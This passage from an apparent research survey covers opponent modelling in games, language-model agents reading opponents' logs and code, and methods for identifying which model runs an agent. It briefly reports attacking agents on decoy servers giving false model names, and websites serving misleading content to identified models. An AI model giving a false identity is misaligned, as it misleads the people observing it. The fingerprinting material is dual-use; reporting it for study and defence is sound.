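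In poker, the same action may be a mistake with some cards and correct with others. The versions that Jeary and Turrini describe assume that the player sees the opponent's cards after every hand. The player then assumes that the opponent would have made the best possible choices everywhere else, so it counts only the mistakes it has seen. When a fold leaves the cards hidden, the player has less evidence of a mistake and can add less to the budget.

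*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* relaxes the guarantee of safety from certainty to high probability. Its algorithm keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's real one. This makes the rock-heavy player exploitable again if the record is long enough. Suppose the observed shares are 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. After 20 rounds, the margin of error (two standard deviations) is so wide that scissors could be more common than rock. After 320 rounds, that margin puts rock at 44% or more and scissors at 30% or less, so paper should earn at least about 0.14 a round, as long as the opponent doesn't change its strategy.

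### When the starting strategy is only approximately an equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Programs for those games solve a simplified version and translate the result back, so their strategies have some weaknesses. Jeary and Turrini extend the method to such programs by lowering the guarantee. In place of the value of the game, they use the worst average result that the program's own starting strategy could suffer:

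v₁′(σ₁) = min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

Suppose a player's starting strategy in rock-paper-scissors is 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. The opponent's best reply is paper, which makes the player lose 0.1 a round on average, so v₁′ is −0.1. If the opponent plays rock instead, the player averages 0, which is 0.1 better than the worst case, so the budget grows by 0.1. Any opponent that doesn't play the best reply therefore adds to the budget, even in a game with no gifts. However, the player is guaranteed an average of only −0.1 a round instead of 0.

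Jeary and Turrini tested this in Kuhn poker, a tiny poker game with one betting round, which they expanded from three cards to six. Their player always acted first, which is a disadvantage, so even perfect play loses 0.061 a hand to an equilibrium opponent. They compared a nearly exact strategy for the six-card game with a cruder one translated from the three-card game. One test opponent played randomly for 100 hands and then switched to a best response for the remaining 900. The table shows average winnings per hand without and with the algorithm that spends its budget in every round:

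| Starting strategy | Guaranteed average | Random opponent | Opponent that turns hostile | Near-equilibrium opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly exact | −0.061 | 0.141 → 0.270 | −0.041 → −0.035 | −0.061 → −0.061 |
| From the three-card game | −0.098 | 0.036 → 0.481 | −0.085 → −0.047 | −0.071 → −0.062 |

Exploitation generally helped or made no difference, even against the opponent that turned hostile. The cruder strategy gained more because its lower guarantee gave it more room to take risks, and against the random opponent it ended up well ahead of the nearly exact one. The exception was the algorithm that saves its budget for the end of the match, which did worse and earned slightly less than the starting strategy alone against the opponent that turned hostile.

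*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that most methods in this area either protect the player against deceptive opponents or keep exploiting effectively when their model of the opponent is inaccurate, but not both.

All these guarantees also depend on the game being zero-sum. In bargaining, both sides can end up with nothing, and the game has no single value to protect. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* proposes a method for such games. The agent sets its confidence in the prediction and the amount it is willing to risk, and the method balances the best response against a worst-case guarantee. The insurer with the $3,017 estimate could apply the same idea by asking for $2,900. It would give up a little more than $100 of what the estimate allows, but the client would accept.

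### AlphaExploitem

The methods described so far calculate a response to an explicit model of the opponent. A neural network can instead learn from practice how to adjust to an opponent's record. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) presents a poker agent of the same name that does this. The agent extends AlphaHoldem, which treats every hand as if it were the first.

AlphaExploitem takes in its own cards, the betting in the current hand, and every action and revealed card from its earlier hands against the same opponent. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, condenses each past hand into a list of numbers. A second transformer combines these lists into a description of the whole session. The rest of the network uses that description, along with the current cards and betting, to choose an action.

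The agent trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider mix of its past versions, and weak players with fixed habits that the researchers wrote by hand. In Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds, one of these weak players raises 95% of the time and another always calls. The researchers tested the agent in Leduc and in standard three-card Kuhn poker, against the weak players from training and others it had not played before.

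The table shows average winnings in big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard forced bet). The last row shows the most a player could win from each opponent by fully knowing its strategy, averaged across opponents.

| Player | Kuhn, 7 training opponents | Kuhn, 7 unseen opponents | Leduc, 8 training opponents | Leduc, 12 unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
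| AlphaExploitem with the history hidden | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Best response | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 1.92 |

In Leduc, access to the history doubled the agent's winnings. Without it, the agent did no better against unseen opponents than an equilibrium strategy would.

AlphaExploitem won a smaller share of the possible amount from unfamiliar opponents than from familiar ones. In Leduc poker, it won 72% from the training opponents and 60% from the unseen ones. In Kuhn poker, its share fell from over 90% to about half. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that it exploits unfamiliar opponents as well as it exploits familiar ones, which is true of its raw winnings in Leduc, but more could be won from the unseen opponents there. Those opponents were also variations and new combinations of the training styles. Only one test opponent, in Kuhn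 poker, changed its strategy during play, alternating between an aggressive style and constant folding every 50 hands.

Against an equilibrium player in Leduc, AlphaExploitem finished training slightly below break-even. This is weak evidence that it is safe from exploitation. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even against the equilibrium strategy of random play, but it loses every round to a player who always chooses scissors. Measuring AlphaExploitem's exploitability would require a best response to it, and Murgoci and colleagues don't report one.

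### StratFormer

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) built a similar agent, StratFormer, and tested it only in Leduc, where they could compute each opponent's exploitability exactly. StratFormer is a single transformer with two outputs, one that chooses the agent's action and one that predicts the opponent's. At each decision by either player, the network receives 25 numbers, 15 of which track how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in different situations.

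StratFormer first learned to imitate an equilibrium strategy. It then practised predicting opponents while still playing that strategy. In the last phase it learned to exploit them, with a training target that mixed the best response to each opponent with equilibrium play. The weight on equilibrium play, λ, depended on the opponent's exploitability, ε:

λ = 0.35 × (1 − ε/0.40) if ε is below 0.40, and 0 otherwise

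The target was therefore 17.5% equilibrium play and 82.5% best response against an opponent with an exploitability of 0.20, and best response alone against opponents at 0.40 or above.

The 50 training opponents were distorted versions of the equilibrium strategy, with extra calling or raising, for example. The 12 test opponents came in six styles, each in a mild and a strong version. Caen and colleagues compared StratFormer with the equilibrium strategy on identical deals. These are some of the results, in big blinds per hand:

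| Opponent | Exploitability | StratFormer's gain over equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0 | −0.050 |
| Rarely raises, mild | 0.15 | −0.058 |
| Calls too often, mild | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Plays many hands aggressively, mild | 0.25 | −0.020 |
| Rarely raises, strong | 0.33 | +0.139 |
| Raises constantly, mild | 0.46 | +0.173 |
| Plays many hands aggressively, strong | 0.60 | +0.193 |
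| Raises constantly, strong | 1.26 | +0.821 |

StratFormer's average gain against the 12 weak opponents was 0.106, but most of it came from the one that raised constantly. Without that opponent, the average is about 0.04, which is less than StratFormer lost against the equilibrium player. StratFormer also did worse than equilibrium play against all three opponents with an exploitability of 0.25 or less, though the smallest of those losses was within the margin of error. An agent that mostly meets competent opponents would therefore do better with equilibrium play than with StratFormer.

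StratFormer's worst result was against the mild version of the player who calls too often. Caen and colleagues suggest that the agent bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. If so, it either misread the opponent or read the opponent correctly but failed to respond suitably.

The gradual training seems to have limited the losses. A version trained without separate phases, and always towards the best response, gained about as much against weak opponents but lost 0.101 against the equilibrium player, twice StratFormer's loss. The comparison is rough because that version played fewer test hands.

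The test opponents were new to StratFormer, but the same procedure had generated both them and the training opponents. The results therefore give little indication of how well it would play against a different kind of opponent. Caen and colleagues leave tests against people, and against opponents who change strategy during a match, to future work.

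## Whether access to records widens the gap between strong and weak agents

AlphaExploitem and StratFormer learned, through long training on small card games, to use an opponent's record. Most agents will have no such training, and some will read records much better than others. If all agents can see each other's records, the better readers may increase their advantage. But a record can also help the weaker side. For example, a poor negotiator who learns that a skilled opponent always gives way after the fourth offer only has to hold out until then.

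To profit from a record, an agent needs access to it, has to infer the opponent's strategy correctly, and then has to choose a suitable action. Suppose a careful agent gets the inference right 90% of the time and the action right 90% of the time, while a careless agent manages only 50% on each. Both play against the rock-heavy player from the earlier examples, and both fall back on random play whenever they fail. Always playing paper earns 0.25 a round against that player, so their average earnings are:

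| What the agents receive | Careful agent | Careless agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The record | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| A correct opponent model | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| The best response itself | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Access to the record alone creates a gap between the agents, because the careful agent uses it better. Adding a correct model of the opponent narrows the gap, because the careless agent can then skip a step it often gets wrong.

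When two agents play each other, their own biases also affect how much each gains from access to records. The earlier player who chose rock 40% of the time loses only 0.10 a round to an opponent who reads its record, while the rock-heavy player loses 0.25. Even if both read records equally well, the player with the smaller bias gains more from seeing the other's record.

### Tournaments with shared logs and open code

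*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) ran tournaments between eight language models in six games, including poker and a tank battle. Each model wrote a program to play for it and could revise the program before each of 15 rounds. A round could include thousands of games, and both models received the logs afterward. They couldn't see each other's code, and they kept nothing from earlier rounds except what they had saved in their own files.

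Both sides therefore had the same record, but most models made little use of it. Although the instructions suggested that models write tools to analyse the logs, many read only the first lines of a log file or calculated how often they had won. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each revision had any basis in what the model had seen, and checked its judgements against human ones in 100 cases. Apart from the two Claude Sonnet models, every model made unfounded revisions in more than 65% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for a defeat in over 17% of rounds, and in about 46% of rounds in BattleSnake, a survival game.

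An agent could read logs poorly and still do well. OpenAI's o3 made unfounded revisions in almost 80% of rounds but came third overall, close behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Writing a good general-purpose program seems to have mattered more than studying the opponent.

The models also recovered badly from losses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to adapt. But part of the drop must be due to the strength of the opponents, because models lose more often to strong opponents and then face the same opponent in the next round.

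In a further test, three of the models received their opponent's code from the previous round. Each pair played ten tournaments of 15 rounds.

| Model | Rounds won, code hidden | Rounds won, code visible | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 74.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 53.2% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 22.7% | 52.9% |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from 38.6 to 51.9 points, which is consistent with openness favouring strong agents. GPT-5 was the only model that improved, yet it opened its opponent's code in about one round in eight. Claude opened it almost every time and won slightly less often than before. GPT-5 may have looked only when it was useful, but these figures don't show that reading the code caused its gain.

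The gain could also be chance. Each model played 20 tournaments, or 300 rounds, under each condition. If every round were independent, the typical error in the change between conditions would be about 4 points, and GPT-5's gain of 7.8 points would be fairly convincing. But a model that wins one round tends to win the next with much the same program. If one model won every round of each tournament, the typical error would be about 14 points. The true figure is between these two.

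The paper doesn't make clear which game the models played. The main text names Core War, in which programs fight inside a simulated computer memory, but an appendix names Halite, a strategy game on a grid. Halite fits the results better, because in the ordinary tournaments GPT-5 was rated above Claude in Halite (1,522 against 1,408) but far below it in Core War (1,199 against 1,641).

In either case, the models were reading code, which takes less inference than a record of past games. Differences in skill could therefore matter more with records than they did with code.

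### Who gains when the inference is already done

*RevengeBench* separates reading a record from using the result. It takes 75 programs from *CodeClash* and asks language models to watch each one play and then write a copy of it. The score is the share of the initial difference in behaviour that the copy removes. If a simple starter program's actions differ from the target's by 0.40 on average and the copy's differ by 0.10, the score is 75%.

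Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance. GPT-5 closed the most, and GPT-oss-120b, a smaller open model, closed the least. Models could also design their own opponents to test the target. This helped DeepSeek v4 Pro the most and GPT-5 a little, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B gained almost nothing on average. The ranking varied by game. In Halite, GPT-5.4-mini closed 73% of the distance, more than GPT-5 did.

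Programs that played better were not noticeably harder to copy. The rank correlation between a target's strength and how hard it was to copy was only 0.10, where 0 means no relationship. A strong agent may therefore be no harder to copy from its record than a weak one. However, all the targets were among the best 15 of the 40 programs in their game, so they didn't differ much in strength.

The benchmark then tested whether information about a target helped models beat it. Five models of differing ability wrote programs to beat fixed targets with no information about the target, with a reconstruction of its code from its behaviour, and with its real code. The weaker models did better with either kind of code than with none, and the advantage lasted. GPT-5 did about equally well in all three conditions, so the information narrowed the gap between them and GPT-5. GPT-5 probably gained little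 because it could already write a strong program without help.

The *CodeClash* test had the opposite result, but the two tests differ in ways that could explain this. Here, the researchers chose targets whose reconstructions were good, so the weaker models received an accurate model of their opponent and could skip the step they were worst at. The targets also never changed and had no access to the challenger's code. In *CodeClash*, opening the code exposed the weaker model's flaws as well as the stronger model's.

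### Longer records

The record of both players' moves grows with every round of a long match, so changes in a player's results indicate how well that player uses it. Wang and colleagues had four language models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple bots, and compared the models with 411 people who had played the same bots in an earlier experiment. Some bots followed a fixed rule, such as playing whatever would beat the other player's last move, 90% of the time. Others looked for patterns in the other player's moves and countered them.

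Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 beat the fixed-rule bots more often than people did. They approached the best possible win rate much sooner, although people who kept playing eventually reached a similar rate. Their advantage was therefore largely speed, which would matter more in a ten-round negotiation than in a 300-round game. But people and GPT OSS 120B did no better than chance against two of the more complex bots, which the other three models could beat. No player could beat the most complex bot.

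GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on. The growing record helped the other players but seems to have made GPT OSS 120B play worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't combine the information in a long history.

The researchers used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to find out what the players were tracking. It produced short programs that predicted each player's moves. The simplest good programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B kept a single count for each of the opponent's three moves. The programs for the Gemini models kept separate counts for each previous move, nine in total, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept 27. The extra counts can reveal rules that simple totals don't, such as always playing whatever beats the other player's last move. The programs match the players' behaviour, but the players may have made their decisions differently.

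All the players generally did worse against bots that adapted to them. None of the fitted programs included the possibility that the opponent was predicting the player's moves.

General ability also does not reliably predict who will do well against an adapting opponent. In the hide-and-seek game of Xie and colleagues, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters lost an average of 4.9 points over 50 rounds as the seeker, against an opponent that modelled its learning. The version with 72 billion parameters lost 13.0, and it also did worse than the smaller one as the hider.

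A longer record helps less when its pattern is irregular. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, tested this with 50 GPT-5 agents that had to forecast how many of them would join a network. Members pay a price to join, and each benefits from every other member. In the paper's introductory example, six people decide whether to attend a conference that costs 4.4. Person 1 values the trip at 1, person 2 at 2, and so on, and each attendee gains another 0.5 for every other attendee. In equilibrium, persons 3 to 6 go. Person 3 gains 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1, while person 2 would lose 0.4 by also going.

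In the full experiment, the price changed from round to round, and the amount of history the agents saw varied. The table shows the typical distance between their forecasts and the equilibrium number of members, out of 50. Agents with no history were typically off by 6.7 when the benefit from other members was weak and by 14.0 when it was strong.

| Price pattern | Weak benefit, shortest history | Weak benefit, longest history | Strong benefit, shortest history | Strong benefit, longest history |
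|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Steadily rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Swinging, with smaller and smaller moves | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Swinging, with larger and larger moves | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

A long history reduced the error under all four price patterns, but much more error remained when prices swung and the benefit from other members was strong. Under three of the four patterns, agents that saw only the last round made larger errors than agents that saw no history.

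All 50 agents ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show whether better models benefit more from a history. It also measures error against the equilibrium rather than the number of agents that actually joined. If the other agents forecast badly, the equilibrium number may not be the most accurate forecast.

### Turning a correct belief into a good action

Some models seem to have the information they need but don't act on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models playing repeated two-action games against opponents that chose each action with a fixed probability. They trained simple detectors that estimated those probabilities from the models' internal activity more accurately than the models did when asked.

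A best response to the detector's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random play, while the best response would have achieved about 97%.

The model may not have done anything sophisticated, because in these games a good estimate of the opponent's strategy is close to a simple count of its past moves. A detector trained directly on the history did nearly as well. The models would have earned more by counting the opponent's moves and playing the best response to the count. They could answer with only a single letter, which gave them little chance to work out a response in writing.

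The models became worse at updating their beliefs as the games went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's internal estimate with the change that Bayes' rule required. By round 10, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial level. In Llama, the detectors could recover the opponent's first and latest moves more easily than those in between.

Putting the detector's estimate into the prompt changed how the models played, but it did not consistently earn them more. GPT-5.4, by contrast, chose much better in Xie and colleagues' test once it was given the opponent's true belief. Its main difficulty was inference, while the open models also had trouble choosing the right action. The comparison is loose because the games and the supplied information differed. But if weaker models often fail to choose the right action, giving them a correct description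 of the opponent will not always help them catch up.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning can also increase the gap. Xie and colleagues had models estimate the opponent's strategy, predict its next move and name the best reply before acting. With this format, GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points over 50 rounds as the hider. Qwen2.5-32B, playing a simple opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones, scored 27 points lower as the seeker and 32 points lower as the hider. The Qwen comparisons also involved other changes in prompts and software, so the format may not account for the whole loss.

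An agent can protect itself from bad decisions by testing a change of strategy before adopting it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, built a system, OASE, which does this. Four agents each follow a short written list of rules, and a language model regularly proposes four revisions for each agent. OASE compares every revision with the current rules in 64 pairs of simulated games, against opponents drawn from an archive of the last eight generations. Both versions face the same opponents and the same random events, so luck has less influence on the comparison. OASE adopts a revision only if it earns on average at least 0.005 more than the current rules.

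In one test, four agents bid in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The equilibrium strategy is to bid 75% of the item's value to the bidder, and the agents started with a rule of bidding 90%. After 15 generations, OASE's agents were 0.057 away from the equilibrium on average, while agents that revised their rules from raw results, without testing the revisions, were 0.133 away. OASE adopted 0.78 revisions per generation across the four agents, compared with 3.98 for the other method. In a second game, where companies choose how much to produce, the two methods' final distances from equilibrium were closer to each other, at 0.065 and 0.077.

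OASE tests its changes, a step that many models in *CodeClash* skipped. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, for example, tested theirs in only about one round in five. A weak agent with a testing routine in its harness might avoid many of its worst mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues used one language model throughout, so they didn't test whether the routine helps weak models more than strong ones. They also didn't try OASE without its archive, so its advantage could come from the testing alone. And the archive contained the opponents' written rules, which reveal more than a record of their behaviour would.

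### Letting software read the record

A weak agent can use a program that someone else wrote to interpret an opponent's record. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write game strategies as computer programs. The rock-paper-scissors program with the best average result combines many ways of predicting the opponent, some of which look at the opponent's last eight moves. There are 6,561 possible sequences of eight moves, far more than the 27 counts that Wang and colleagues' program for GPT 5.1 used. An agent with a much weaker model can run such a program too.

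Software can also shorten the record. *SAGE* (2026) gives a language model a summary of the opponent's recent behaviour, because full records of past games can contain irrelevant information. A summary might help a model like GPT OSS 120B, whose results got worse as its history grew.

Summaries may not help weaker models catch up. In one test, *RevengeBench* replaced the raw logs with written descriptions of the target's behaviour. GPT-5's copies of the target were almost as accurate, with their average distance from it rising from 0.16 to 0.17. For GPT-5.4-mini, the distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35, mostly because of two of the five games. GPT-5 may have been better at filling in details that the descriptions left out.

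An analysis of an opponent can also fail if it comes from that opponent's games against someone else. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) measured a language model's habits in rock-paper-scissors against one opponent and found that they did not give a different opponent a simple rule for winning. A program that tried to track and exploit the model's patterns averaged −0.118, so it lost to the model overall. A weak agent that relies on a borrowed analysis could therefore do worse than if it had played at random.

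### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing tests each leave out part of the comparison. *CodeClash* hid the code from both players or showed it to both, so it can't separate what each side gained by reading from what it lost by being read. *RevengeBench* gave information only to the challenger. A better experiment would pair a strong agent with a weak one and vary each side's access to the other's record separately. In a zero-sum game, this gives four average scores for the strong agent:

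| | Weak agent has no record | Weak agent has the record |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent has no record | s₀₀ | s₀₁ |
| Strong agent has the record | s₁₀ | s₁₁ |

The strong agent gains s₁₀ − s₀₀ if only it reads the records, and the weak agent gains s₀₀ − s₀₁ if only it reads them. Open records, which both agents can read, widen the gap if s₁₁ is greater than s₀₀.

The experiment has to measure s₁₁, the score when both players read each other's records, directly because two readers can respond to each other in ways that can't be predicted from the other scores. For example, if only the player with the smaller rock bias reads the rock-heavy player's record, it gains 0.25 a round by always playing paper. If only the rock-heavy player reads, it gains 0.10 the same way. If both read, both play paper and every round is a tie.

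Two more conditions would show where weak agents fail. In the first, agents would receive the record and a correct model of the opponent. In the second, they would also receive the best response. If the gap shrinks mainly in the first condition, weak agents have trouble inferring the opponent's behaviour from the record, and if it shrinks mainly in the second, they have trouble choosing how to respond.

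The researchers would have to rate the agents' skill beforehand, in games without records and against other opponents. Otherwise an agent could count as strong only because it reads records well. They would also need far more games than the *CodeClash* test had. If the strong agent wins about half of its matches, each condition needs about 800 independent matches to reduce the typical error in the difference between two conditions' win rates to 2.5 percentage points.

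Some of the material needed to test this already exists. *MINDGAMES* (2026) published complete logs of 29,571 games from a competition with 944 submitted agents, along with a fixed set of reference agents that anyone can play against. Researchers could give a new agent the logs of a reference agent's earlier games and see whether its results improve. Colonel Blotto, one of the competition's four games, would suit this test because two players secretly divide troops among several battlefields over repeated rounds, so each has a reason to study the other's habits.

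The reference agents all come from a division for models with fewer than nine billion parameters, so a test of strong agents would need others as well. The choice of game also matters, because the competition's rankings were more reliable in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma than in Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, where they partly reflected which agents benefited from opponents' invalid moves.

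The experiment should also use current models. *CodeClash* tested open code with three models, all from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated that test with models from late 2026. Newer models may read logs much better. If the weaker ones improve the most, open records could affect the gap less than they did in 2025.

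## Identifying which model runs an agent, and attempts to hide it

In most of the tests so far, players learned about an opponent from that opponent's own games. An observer without those games can still pool the records of other agents running on the same model, if it can identify the model.

The starting counts described earlier are a simple way to do this. If a player of rock-paper-scissors knows that other agents on its opponent's model play rock half the time, it might replace the usual counts of 1, 1 and 1 for rock, paper and scissors with 10, 5 and 5, which puts rock at 50% before the first move. Those counts carry as much weight as 20 of the opponent's own moves. If the opponent then plays 5 rocks, 5 papers and 10 scissors, the counts become 15, 10 and 15, and the forecast for rock falls to 37.5%. An observer who expects different harnesses to make agents on the same model behave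 very differently should start with smaller counts, such as 2, 1 and 1. The same 20 moves would then lower the forecast for rock to 29%.

Pooling can backfire if the observer gets the model wrong. Suppose two models are equally common. One is rock-heavy, and the other plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. Paper earns 0.25 a round against the rock-heavy model but loses 0.25 against the other. Rock breaks even against the rock-heavy model and earns 0.25 against the other, so an observer who can't tell them apart should always play rock. Its average earnings depend on how often it identifies the model correctly:

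| Correct identifications | Best plan | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | Always rock | 0.125 |
| 67% | Either plan | 0.125 |
| 75% | Paper against the apparent rock-heavy model, rock against the other | 0.156 |
| 90% | The same | 0.213 |
| 100% | The same | 0.250 |

In this example, an observer who is right less than two thirds of the time should ignore its own identification.

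Knowing which model runs an agent lets others do more than predict its moves. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a website could refuse to serve certain models, or show them misleading content that other visitors never see. It could also fill its pages with distractions that make an expensive model run up its owner's bill. A seller could exploit a model's known buying habits.

### How a website identifies a model

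An observer can identify the model behind an agent passively, by only watching the agent, or actively, by giving it questions or tasks that the observer chooses. Lugoloobi and colleagues studied passive identification, using only what an ordinary web page can record.

The researchers first collected labelled traces, recordings of visits where the model is known. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked through the same 1,050 tasks in the same harness. The tasks came in four sets, two of questions to answer from Wikipedia and two of products to find on Amazon. A script in each page logged every click, scroll, key press and page change to the millisecond. Collection took about three days, and the models accessed through paid services cost $2,890.

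The researchers then turned each visit into 41 numbers. Some describe timing, such as the delay before the first action, how much the gaps between actions vary, and whether the agent slows down during the visit. Others describe the actions, such as how widely the clicks are scattered, how far down the page the agent scrolls, and what share of its key presses are keys like Enter and Backspace. The researchers left out network addresses and browser details.

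They then trained classifiers on half of the tasks, tuned them on a quarter, and tested them on the remaining quarter. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, performed best of the five kinds they tried. It relied mostly on timing. Retraining it on all 14 models takes about three seconds, so a website can easily add a new model once it has that model's traces.

### What the scores mean

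The main measure in these studies is F1, which combines two ways of being right. Suppose a test contains 75 visits by one model. The classifier attributes 80 visits to that model and is right about 60 of them. Its precision, the share of those attributions that are correct, is 60/80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the model's visits that it found, is 60/75, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

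F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 ÷ 1.55 = 0.77

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by attributing every visit to the same model. Macro F1 is the average of the models' F1 scores, with each model counting equally.

The highest F1 that Lugoloobi and colleagues report, 96%, is for identifying one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The macro F1 over all 14 models was 79% and 75% on the two sets of questions, and 74% and 73% on the two sets of shopping tasks. Guessing would score about 7%. The hardest model to identify, GLM-4.6V-Flash, had an F1 of 45% on one of the shopping sets.

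Better agents were no harder to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of one set of questions correctly and was identified with an F1 of 69%, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered only 3% correctly and was identified with an F1 of 90%. Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and F1 was 0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

The classifier needs a fairly long visit. After 10 recorded events, its macro F1 averaged 0.27. It reached 0.56 after 50 events and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 it achieved on complete visits. The task also gets harder with more candidate models. On one set of Wikipedia questions, macro F1 fell from 0.97 with two candidates to 0.78 with fourteen, and real websites may have to distinguish many more.

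### New tasks, websites and harnesses

The fingerprint depends heavily on what the agent is doing and which harness it uses. These are the results when the training and test visits came from different conditions. The harness tests used only six models, so guessing would score about 0.17 on them.

| Training visits | Models | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same set of tasks as the test | 14 | 0.73–0.79 |
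| Other set of tasks on the same website | 14 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Both sets of tasks on the same website | 14 | 0.71–0.81 |
| The other website | 14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Same harness as the test | 6 | 0.80–0.83 |
| The other harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Both harnesses | 6 | 0.74–0.81 |

A classifier trained on one harness was close to useless on the other. Training it on traces from both restored most of its accuracy on visits from those same two harnesses. One classifier can therefore handle several harnesses it was trained on, but it was not tested on a third. A website needs labelled traces of each model in each harness it wants to recognise.

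If changing the harness alters an agent's clicks and pauses this much, it may also alter how the agent bargains, so the safest records to pool are those from agents with the same model and harness.

The software that serves the model matters less. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open models on two different serving programs and trained the classifier on visits from only one. The classifier's macro F1 on visits from the other program was 0.83 to 0.84.

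### Models that the observer has never seen

A closed-set classifier assigns every visitor to one of the models it trained on, so it always misidentifies a new model. An open-set classifier can also label a visitor's model as unknown. To test open-set classification, Lugoloobi and colleagues left each of the 14 models out of training in turn. They measured how well the classifier distinguished the missing model's visits from those of known models, using AUC, as in the bargaining forecasts. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

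Most models scored above 0.60, which is better than chance but too low to rely on. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.84. On that same set of questions, Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it. When it was left out of training, it scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four task sets, so its visits must have looked like those of some other model. An observer could then confidently apply the wrong model's records to it.

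### Giving an agent test tasks

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, used active identification on coding agents. Their system, LIDAR, lets a customer check whether a remote service is running the model it advertises. The customer's agent carries out three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- It fixes a bug, either with or without an instruction to run the tests afterwards.
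- It runs a set of tests, which either works normally or fails once with a temporary error.
- It changes a function, and the existing tests either agree with the written instructions or contradict them.

Models can take different steps to produce the same correct program. In one example, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the edited file again before finishing, and MiniMax M3 looked up related code and ran the tests. LIDAR describes the six runs with 272 numbers and compares them with 15 reference samples for each model. It doesn't use response times, so random delays would not affect it.

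The researchers tested LIDAR on 24 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in three harnesses. It identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, compared with 67% to 81% for the best older method in each harness. LIDAR had separate references for each harness, and the researchers did not test it on a harness without them.

LIDAR also did fairly well with unknown models. With 16 models in its reference library, it correctly named 71% to 76% of samples from those models and wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of samples from four other models to ones in the library. The four unknown models came from families in the library, which probably made them harder to recognise as unknown. LIDAR's preparation had included four different unknown models, while the website classifier's had included none.

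A trading partner usually can't ask an agent to fix bugs, so the partner would have to build its tests into the deal, for example by sending a form with contradictory instructions and watching what the agent does.

### Identifying an agent from what it writes

Security researchers have tried something similar with agents that break into computers. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers that require information before handing over what the attacker wants. The defender can therefore decide what the agent has to write, even though it can't question the attacking model or see its reasoning. Some servers require the model's name, and some require a written explanation for each request.

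Across 15 models, the researchers could identify the model in 84% to 90% of attacks, depending on the server, just by asking the agent. About a third of the attacks included at least one false name, often that of a retired model, so the researchers used the first name that was not on a list of common false answers.

Writing style alone identified the model in 45% and 54% of attacks on the two servers that collected text, compared with about 7% for guessing. With a harness that was missing from the training data, accuracy fell only to 41% and 51%. This was a much smaller drop than for clicks and pauses, probably because the model writes the text itself while the harness controls much of the timing. Agents that bargain in free text may therefore be easier to recognise across harnesses than agents that only click.

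The harness also affects an agent's observable behaviour, such as how long it waits for a slow command and whether it runs several commands at once. Pasquini and colleagues used fixed rules based on such differences and, in 92% of attacks, correctly identified which of four harnesses the agent was using. An observer could therefore identify the harness first and then use a model classifier trained for that harness.

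### Identifying an agent from encrypted traffic

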